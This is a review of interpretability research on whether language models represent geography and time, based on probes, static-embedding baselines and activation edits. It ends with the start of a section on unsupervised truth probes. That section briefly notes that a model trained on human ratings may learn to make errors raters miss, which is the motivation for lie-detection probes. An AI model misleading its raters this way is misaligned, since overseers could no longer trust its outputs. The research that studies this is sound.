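Some place names still leak information about location. About a quarter of the world places had names such as "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the token they probe is not the name of a state. But "Iowa" is still in the input, and a transformer's later tokens can take in information from earlier ones. The state's location is therefore enough to get the location of these places roughly right.

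At every layer, they fitted a ridge regression to the residual stream at the last token of each name. Besides R², they report a score of their own, the proximity error. An error of 500 kilometres is serious on the East Coast of the United States, where it passes over several large cities, and trivial in Siberia. So for each place i, with true position yᵢ and predicted position ŷᵢ, they count how many predictions land closer to the true position than the place's own prediction does:

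proximity error of i = the share of places j for which ‖ŷⱼ − yᵢ‖ < ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖.

A perfect probe scores 0, and random predictions score 0.5 on average.

### How accurate the maps are

In both families of models, R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits earlier work on how models recall facts, which found that early and middle layers add information about a subject at the last token of its name. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes trained on the layer 60% of the way through each model. The non-linear probe has one hidden layer of 256 units.

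| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² can make a map sound more precise than it is. The typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true values. For an R² of 0.911, the error is 30% of the spread of places across the world. For New York it is 80% of the spread across the city, only a little better than putting every school and bridge at the average location. If the headlines are spread evenly over the decade, an R² of 0.746 means a typical error of about a year and a half.

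Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improves the scores and sometimes lowers them. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the representations are linear, or at least linearly decodable. "Linearly decodable" is the safer description, because testing one small non-linear probe that does no better doesn't show how the model stores a location.

The scores rise with model size, most of all for New York, where the names are the most obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the large gap between the Llama and Pythia models comes from the amount of training text, since the Llama models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and the Pythia models on 300 billion.

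Gurnee and Tegmark regard their results as confirmation that larger models encode more geographic information, as the 2021 results had suggested. Comparing the two studies doesn't quite support this, because the newer one used ten times as many labelled names, which would improve a probe on any model. Comparing Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-70B is fairer, since the names and the method are the same. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run their probes on static embeddings, which had been hard to beat in 2021, but other researchers later did.

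### What the prompt changes

In these experiments the input is only the name of a place, with no question about its location. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting questions such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" in front of the name, but this made little or no difference. Neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or in New York. A likely reason is that the model is trained to predict the next token, and the text after a name may mention the country, the weather or a nearby town. Computing the location helps with those predictions even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

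Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, probably because capitals break a name into unfamiliar tokens, but the drop was smaller. The conclusion that the representations are "fairly robust" to prompting therefore holds for sensible prompts but not for random tokens.

Gurnee and Tegmark got noticeably better scores on headlines when they added a full stop and probed that token instead of the last word. They suggest that the model gathers a summary of a sentence at the full stop.

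### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no representation of latitude, only a separate feature for each country, which is on when a place is in that country. A probe could still produce a good map by giving each country's feature a weight equal to the country's latitude.

An example with three invented countries shows how well this works. Each country has two cities, one five degrees north of its centre and one five degrees south, and the activation for a city encodes only its country.

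| Country | Activation | Latitudes of its two cities | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | (1, 0, 0) | 65° and 55° | 60° |
| Midland | (0, 1, 0) | 35° and 25° | 30° |
| Surland | (0, 0, 1) | 5° and −5° | 0° |

A linear probe with weights (60, 30, 0) puts every city at the centre of its country. Its squared errors add up to 6 × 25 = 150, and the squared deviations from the mean latitude of 30° add up to 3,750, so

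R² = 1 − 150/3,750 = 0.96.

This is higher than the 0.911 for Llama-2-70B, and the probe would also score well on new cities in the same three countries. But the model only sorts cities by country. The three vectors are all equally far apart, so nothing in the activations puts Norland north of Midland. The probe learns the latitudes 60, 30 and 0 from the labels, and if the labels had put Norland on the equator and Surland in the far north, it would have fitted that map just as well.

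#### Leaving out a whole country

If the map comes from the labels, the probe should fail on a country whose labels were left out of its training data. Without Norland's cities, the first coordinate is zero in every training example, so a ridge probe gives it no weight. The constant term is 15°, the mean latitude of the four remaining cities, and the probe puts both of Norland's cities there, south of Midland. If the activations had also contained a direction for latitude, a probe could have learned it from Midland and Surland and extended it to Norland.

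Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets. For each block of the data, such as one country or one century, they fitted a probe to the rest of the data and measured its proximity error on that block. They also held out whole types of name, such as all natural places. The table gives the average errors for Llama-2-70B. "Seen" means that the probe's training data included other members of the block or type.

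| Dataset | Block | Block seen | Block held out | Type seen | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
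| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a block is held out of training, the error for world places more than doubles but stays far below the chance value of 0.5, and the error for time hardly changes. A probe trained without anyone from a particular century can still date people from that century almost as well as a probe trained with them, which would be impossible if the model had only an unrelated feature for each century.

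An error of 0.5 is easy to beat here, though, because it is the score for random predictions, and a probe that relied on country labels would guess the middle of the map for held-out places. Suppose places lie evenly along a line, and a probe predicts every location correctly except those of the held-out places, which it puts at the midpoint. A held-out place near the midpoint then has few other places closer to it than its own prediction, while one near the end of the line has about half of them closer. The average error over the line is 0.375. The errors for world places and all three time datasets are also well below 0.375, but New York's 0.433 is above it and close to the random score.

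Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probes placed the held-out countries and US states. The probes tended to get the direction right but not the distance. A northern country, for example, would appear to the north, but not as far north as it should. They consider this weak evidence that the model has learned its own spatial features, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

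It is weak because features that cross borders would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model also has a feature, "snowy", that is on for Norland's two cities and for Midland's northern city at 35°, and that we again train the probe without Norland. To fit the latitudes of Midland's two cities, the probe has to give "snowy" a weight of 10. With a very small penalty on the weights, the constant is 12.5, so the probe puts Norland at 22.5°. That is in the right direction, north of the training average of 15°, but far short of 60°, and the model still has no representation of latitude.

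Real places share many such features, including climates, languages, religions and mountain ranges. Gurnee and Tegmark's test rules out only the simplest version of the objection, in which the yes-or-no features exactly match the boundaries of countries or decades. They concede that it can't rule out a hierarchy of features that doesn't follow those boundaries.

#### Cities, lakes and books

A similar worry applies to types of name. The model might store the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of lakes along another, and a probe fitted to both would add the two directions. A probe fitted without lakes would then fail on them.

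The last two columns of the table show that this mostly doesn't happen. The error for world places rises from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures, where the types are occupations, it doesn't rise at all. The main exception is the dataset of songs, films and books, where the error rises from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ranks the held-out works well by date, and Gurnee and Tegmark think it gets the overall level wrong because the types have different distributions over time. In each dataset they left out only the less common types, so songs, for example, were always in the training data.

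#### Fewer numbers to fit

To limit how much a probe could memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the largest principal components of each activation, the directions along which the activations vary most. This left the probes with a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights.

They scored these probes by R² and by the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the predictions with the true order. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². So a few components can put places roughly in order from south to north, but predicting their latitudes accurately takes many more. Gurnee and Tegmark again infer that the model has its own coordinates and the probe needs the extra weights to convert them.

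This is stronger evidence against memorisation than against the country-label objection. A model that only grouped places by continent would also have large principal components that separate the continents, and the continent alone is enough to put places roughly in order.

### Space neurons and time neurons

None of these tests shows that the model uses the locations it computes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of this in the model's neurons, of which each transformer layer contains thousands. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Its input weights work much like a linear probe, except that they are learned through next-token prediction, without coordinates as labels.

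Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the weights of a fitted probe, then used those neurons' weights as probes. Single neurons predicted a place's position or an event's date fairly well, for every type of name in the datasets. They call this very strong evidence that the model has learned these features and uses them. They add that a fitted probe gives a rough upper bound on how well the model represents location, and that a single neuron gives a lower bound because models tend to spread a feature over many neurons.

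Gurnee and Tegmark tested one time neuron directly, number 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B. They fixed its activation at a series of values and had the model predict the decade in which a famous song, film and book came out. In all three cases, changing this activation was enough to change the predicted decade. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer.

They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, by fixing the neuron's activation at zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. They then looked for the words on which the model's prediction loss had risen most. With one space neuron off, the ten largest increases were all in passages about climate, such as one giving the code for a tropical savanna. With the other off, the largest increase was on the word "Europe" at the end of a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of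 the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss rose by 1.97, so the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its previous probability. Four more of the ten largest increases were also on the word "Europe".

These neurons clearly affect what the model predicts about places, but they don't look much like coordinates. One seems to respond to tropical climates and the other to Europe. A set of regional features like these is the alternative raised in the country-label objection. The results for the time neurons are harder to interpret. For both, the worst cases were mostly words from song and album titles. Only two of the twenty involved completing a year, both for neuron 3,610. Many of the test articles were about recent entertainment, so a neuron for pop music might have given similar results.

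This intervention is small compared with the edits to Othello-GPT, which researchers checked on many different boards. Gurnee and Tegmark changed one neuron and tested the effect on three works. They did not move a city's representation along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then give the city different neighbours. They explain that such experiments are hard to design because their models had trouble with basic questions about relations in space and time unless the models could reason in several steps.

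### "Literal world models" and "basic ingredients"

The paper's main claim became more modest after the first version, in which Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their results supported the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Gary Marcus quoted this sentence in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results, but argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models", meaning that an activation can correlate with latitude without representing it.

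Gurnee and Tegmark presented the revised paper as a poster at ICLR in 2024, and in it they claim only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They say in the introduction that representations of space and time do not amount to a dynamic causal world model, which could be used to work out what would happen if something changed. This answers part of Marcus's complaint, because a map can be useful without being a theory of how the world works, but not the part about whether the map is in the model.

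The revised paper's discussion section still concludes that predicting the next token is enough to learn "a literal map of the world", given a large enough model and enough data. The experiments support the weaker claim that the activations contain enough information about places for a supervised probe to draw a map, and that some of that information carries over to countries absent from the probe's training data. It is still unclear how much of the map's shape was in the activations before the probe was fitted.

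Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model stores positions on a mesh of reference points at several scales, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points at each scale. In the invented world, a town on the border between Norland and Midland would have the activation (½, ½, 0), and the probe would put it at 45°, halfway between the two centres. The mesh resembles the country labels in the objection, except that a place can belong partly to several regions. Larger models would have more reference points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities.

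They suggest looking for the reference points with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into a long list of directions without using any labels. A map found this way could not have come from the coordinates given to a probe. They also suggest probing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to see whether separate features for being in particular places form a geometry at a particular point or gradually.

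## 2024 to 2026: world map or word statistics

Without a baseline from static word embeddings, Gurnee and Tegmark's scores don't show how much of the map comes from the language model rather than from simple word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) added that baseline, using the places and historical figures Gurnee and Tegmark had released.

### The same names without a language model

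Barenholtz used three pretrained sets of embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give each word a vector of 300 numbers. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" is the midpoint between those for "Caspian" and "sea". He then fitted ridge regressions, using the original study's split into training and test names.

The averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Probes on the Llama-2 models had reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. The typical error in a place's position was 64% to 71% of the spread of places across the world for the word vectors, and about 35% for Llama-2-7B.

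He also looked for words whose vectors lie close to those of places in one part of the world. Eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to words such as "Mozambican" and "dengue". Places' similarity to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

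An average of word vectors can't distinguish between places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table covers the names that have such a vector.

| Vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Figures, R² | Figures, median error |
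|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. However, their median error on coordinates is twice Pythia's. Pythia's predictions are much closer to the true positions for most places, but some must be very far off, and R² weights large errors heavily.

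The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because each one is already tied to a specific place or person, while a language model has to work out the identity from the name. And they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the score once the identity is known.

Averaging Llama-2-7B's input vectors over a name's tokens gives 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static embeddings. The rise to 0.88 comes from the model's layers, which process the name in context.

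### Right country, wrong town

Barenholtz argues that this rise comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations would also help with. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the probes. The invented world of Norland, Midland and Surland gave 0.96 for the same reason.

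To measure accuracy inside countries, he subtracted each country's mean from the predictions and from the true positions, then correlated the remainders. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no correlation in this comparison exceeded 0.12.

The result for centuries is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model had a genuine timeline, and the probe's errors had nothing to do with which century a person died in. If w is the share of the variance that lies within centuries, the expected correlation within centuries is

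r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) ).

Here w is only 0.004. With Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.78 on the full set of figures, the expected r is 0.12, which matches Barenholtz's measurement. For Pythia, the expected and measured values are both 0.10. The errors are so large compared with a century that even a genuine timeline would look almost useless within one.

The same formula supports him on places, where w is about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. An evenly noisy map with Llama-2-7B's R² would give within-country correlations of 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The measured correlations are only 0.35 and 0.23, so the probes are better at finding the country than at finding the place within it.

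But one probe fitted to the whole world may miss some of the information in the activations. Barenholtz removed whatever a linear map could predict from the country alone and fitted a new probe to the remainder. For Llama-2-7B, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what static embeddings could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model has a fair amount of information about position within a country, most of which can't be linearly predicted from the static embeddings. Some of it may come from names like "Iowa's Dallas County", which state the region.

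In his hardest test, he left out one continent at a time. Every probe then did worse than guessing the mean position of the held-out places. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the places at random. Gurnee and Tegmark had left out one country at a time, which is easier because the training data still include that country's neighbours.

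For dates, he divided the figures into five periods of equal size and left out each in turn. Llama-2-7B reached 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero. The language models thus contain a little information about time that carries over to unseen periods and that the static vectors lack.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on held-out names, can't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations. He does not conclude that language models lack such a model. He notes that Llama-2-7B was the largest model he tested, that larger ones may generalize better, and that averaging word vectors probably understates how much can be decoded from word associations. His comparison leaves out experiments that change a model's activations.

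### How word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive conditions under which word associations themselves have the shape of a map. Under those conditions, word associations and a map are not competing explanations, although the comparison treats them that way.

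They start from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together and Pᵢ is the overall frequency of word i. Algorithms such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate this table, wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. The principal components of the word vectors are then the eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

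The theory's main assumption is that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j in time or space. January and March, for example, would have the same excess as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

#### The twelve months

We number the months from 0 to 11 and assume that the excess c, on an arbitrary scale, falls steadily as the gap between two months grows.

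| Gap in months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The eigenvectors of this table are waves that go up and down k times a year. To check this for the wave cos(θj), with θ = 2πk/12, multiply it by row i of the table and add up the results. The months d places before and after month i have the same excess, and together they contribute

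c_d [cos θ(i − d) + cos θ(i + d)] = 2c_d cos(θd) cos(θi).

This is the wave's own value at month i, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on i. The eigenvalue is the total of these numbers:

λₖ = c₀ + 2(c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + … + c₅ cos 5θ) + c₆ cos 6θ.

Sine waves work in the same way and have the same eigenvalues. In the example, λ₁ is 14.9, λ₃ is 2.0, λ₅ is 1.1 and the rest are zero. The once-a-year cosine and sine together account for 83% of the variance in the twelve vectors. Their coordinates for month i are

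1.58 × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

so the months form a circle in calendar order. The faster waves add small ripples in other dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues find that the excess in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the gap, which again makes the slowest waves the largest. The months lie around a circle in both word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

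#### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, so the waves need not fit into the range a whole number of times. If the excess falls off slowly, the first component rises from one end of the timeline to the other like half a sine wave, the second rises and falls, and later ones oscillate faster. Plotting the first two gives an open arch instead of a circle. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about the wars upset the symmetry.

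A linear probe can recover a date from such waves by adding them up. In the simplest case, where the timeline wraps around, let x be a position between −1 and 1. Then

x = (2/π) [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …].

The probe's weights supply the coefficients of the sine waves. One sine wave gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76 and five give 0.89. Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, and the probe's error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components.

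This may also explain why Gurnee and Tegmark needed only a few principal components to put places roughly in order but many more to locate them accurately. If the model's coordinates are waves, the slow ones give the rough order and the fast ones fill in the detail.

Places are usually scattered unevenly, so the waves have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues computed the components numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that the excess falls exponentially with distance. The largest components vary slowly across the country, and those of word embeddings and Gemma look similar. This evidence is weaker than that for months and years because it rests on comparing pictures. They also left out Gemma's largest component, which reflected how many tokens a state's name has.

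#### Deleting the months' shared sentences

The circle doesn't depend on how often the months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the excess for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

Other words fill the gap. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a season tᵢ, so that its probability at time of year t is

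P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero. Averaging over the year makes the excess for any two words depend only on the gap between their seasons. So many words share this pattern that deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the main eigenvectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

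#### What this means for the probe results

The country-label objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's map assumes that the vectors for Norland, Midland and Surland are all equally far apart. If countries that are farther apart on the map are mentioned together less often, Norland's vector is closer to Midland's than to Surland's before anyone fits a probe. The success of static embeddings is then evidence that text contains a map, but not that the model lacks one.

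It is less clear how strongly this shape is present in a language model's raw activations. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) compared the distances between countries' activations with the real distances, without fitting a probe. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call these findings neither highly robust nor conclusive.

The wave theory also changes what a failed continent test means. Suppose a model stored longitude perfectly, as a position on a circle, and a probe learned from places spread evenly between 0° and 150° east. The best weighted sum would be about

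75° + 68° × sin(longitude − 75°).

For a place at 100° west, this gives 69° east, an error of 169°. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error there was 152.5°. This kind of failure rules out coordinates that continue in a straight line across the whole world, but not a curved map. Word vectors failed by almost as much, so the test doesn't favour the language model over them.

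### Circles in weekday arithmetic

If both static embeddings and language models contain such shapes, the important question is whether the language model computes with them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which Gurnee and Tegmark coauthored, tested this using the days of the week and the months of the year.

They first found the circles without using labels. They grouped similar directions found by a sparse autoencoder and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

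"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, they would count as two one-dimensional features. A circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other.

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly.

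To edit the starting day, they fitted a linear probe that maps the five largest principal components to a point on a circle, (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7) for day number a. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt with the other day. When they tried points all over the plane, the answer depended on the angle.

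This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because the edit left little information about the day other than the circle. A model can have the circles and still be unable to do the arithmetic, though. GPT-2 has them, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right.

#### Seven points or a ring?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* but rejected that interpretation.

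In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, and stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day in a way that affects its answers, but not on the ring.

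When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They admit that weekdays may be an easy case for this conclusion because there are only seven. Colours or places could behave differently.

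They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation. According to the paper's title, Llama reasons about such concepts with base-10 addition. The edits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B still changed the answers. But an edit that changes the starting day shows only that the model reads the day from the circle, and the model could then do the addition another way.

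### Editing birth years and places

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran the kind of editing experiment that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out. They tested six properties: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude.

For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model for the value, for example "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then used partial least squares regression, which finds a small number of directions in the activations that vary together with a target. Their target was the model's own answer, not the true value, so a good fit doesn't require the model to be right. With Llama 2 13B, R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. For year of birth, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91.

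Next, they added each direction to the activations of held-out names at 80 different strengths and recorded the answers. Without an edit, the model correctly said that Popper was born in 1902. Along one of the six directions they tried, the answer moved from 1880 at one extreme to 2012 at the other. The rank correlation between strength and answer was 0.98, although the answer often stayed the same over several steps and then jumped. Along another direction, the answer fell to 1619 as the edit grew stronger and then went back up to 1888.

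An edit along the main population direction could lower the model's answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 12,000 or raise it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. The model evidently used the edited value even when it made no sense for a town.

Heinzerling and Inui report that all the models they tested have directions for several numeric properties, such as birth year, along which editing the activations raises or lowers the model's answer. These edits show that the activations affect the answer and don't merely correlate with dates, but they don't show whether the model has a continuous timeline. A model with a separate feature for each period could produce the same ordered answers, because moving along the fitted direction would strengthen the features for later periods and weaken those for earlier ones.

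Chen and colleagues fitted probes that predict a city's coordinates from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They then used the probe's gradient to change the activation for a city such as Tokyo, moving the predicted position either closer to the true one or further away. Moving it closer made the model better at naming the city's country, and moving it away made the model worse.

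*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that these models learned only to predict text, so comparing their answers with the truth is the wrong measure of success. It also objects that Chen and colleagues edited the activations only towards or away from the real map, without testing any other structure they might match.

The choice of question is another problem, because the intervention would affect even a model that only sorted cities by country. A probe for coordinates would draw on that model's country features. Moving an activation towards the true coordinates also adds information about the answer, so an improvement doesn't show that the activation already contained it.

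*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar edits for relations between objects, such as "left of" and "above". The experimenters added a spatial direction to the activation at the last token before the model answered, with 100 samples for each of six relations. They concluded that the model uses its spatial representation, though this evidence concerns the layout of a scene, not geography.

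### When a structure counts as a map

In a discussion of grammar, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies three conditions for saying that a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the model must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe can test only the first condition, and damaging the information tests the second. The third is supported if shifting an activation towards the correct value improves the answer, because this suggests that the model had misrepresented the property.

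By this standard, Barenholtz is right that probe scores alone don't establish a world model. But his own tests found information in the language models that the static vectors didn't have, which is evidence against the stronger claim, one he doesn't make, that decoding reveals only word associations. And if Karkada and colleagues are right, word associations can themselves form a map, just as a cartographer can reconstruct the layout of a country from a table of distances between its towns without surveying the land.

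On this second view, the structure can come from word statistics as long as the model computes with it. This is the better standard, but these experiments haven't yet shown that models meet it for geography. The weekday circle comes closest, because moving a point around it changes the model's answer to an addition problem. The edits to birth years show that a direction controls the answer to a direct question. The edits to cities changed how well a model named the country, but a list of countries could also explain that result.

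A better test would make one edit and check several answers. If a model uses a map, moving Oslo to 40° south should change its answers about Oslo's nearest cities, its July weather and the length of a flight to Cape Town, and the new answers should agree with one another. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest. A story could put a town called New Warsaw in Queensland. A static vector for the name would still lie close to those of Polish places, but a model that tracks locations should put the town in Australia.

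## 2022 to 2023: the first truth probes and their failures

Gurnee and Tegmark could check their latitude probes against a database, but researchers who probe for truth hope to learn from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, even when its output can't be trusted and nobody can check the statement independently.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give two reasons not to rely on a model's output. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may learn to make errors that the raters don't notice. Human labels have the same weakness, so Burns, Ye and colleagues designed a probe that needs no labels.

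### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The two texts form a contrast pair. For film reviews, the two endings are "positive" and "negative".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
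3. Normalize the activations by subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each of those.
4. Fit a linear probe p(x) = σ(θ·h + b) to the normalized activations h by minimising the average over all pairs of

   [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

5. Answer "Yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above ½.

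Without the third step, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No". After normalization, both groups have a mean of zero. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then tell the groups apart with lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

The table works out the loss for four pairs.

| Pair | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
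|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent, both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Inconsistent, both false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first term penalizes contradictions and the second penalizes indecision. Both are necessary, because a probe could minimize the first alone by always outputting 0.5 and the second alone by always outputting 0.

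The loss also pushes the probe towards extreme answers, however uncertain the model may be. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the probe's outputs therefore can't be read as the model's degrees of belief.

The loss also doesn't determine which answer means "true", since swapping the two probabilities in a pair leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct labels and kept the better one, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

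### Better than asking the model

They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-or-no questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model a question without giving examples and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The calibrated version of zero-shot prompting shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. The table leaves out a sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

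| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 76.8% | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

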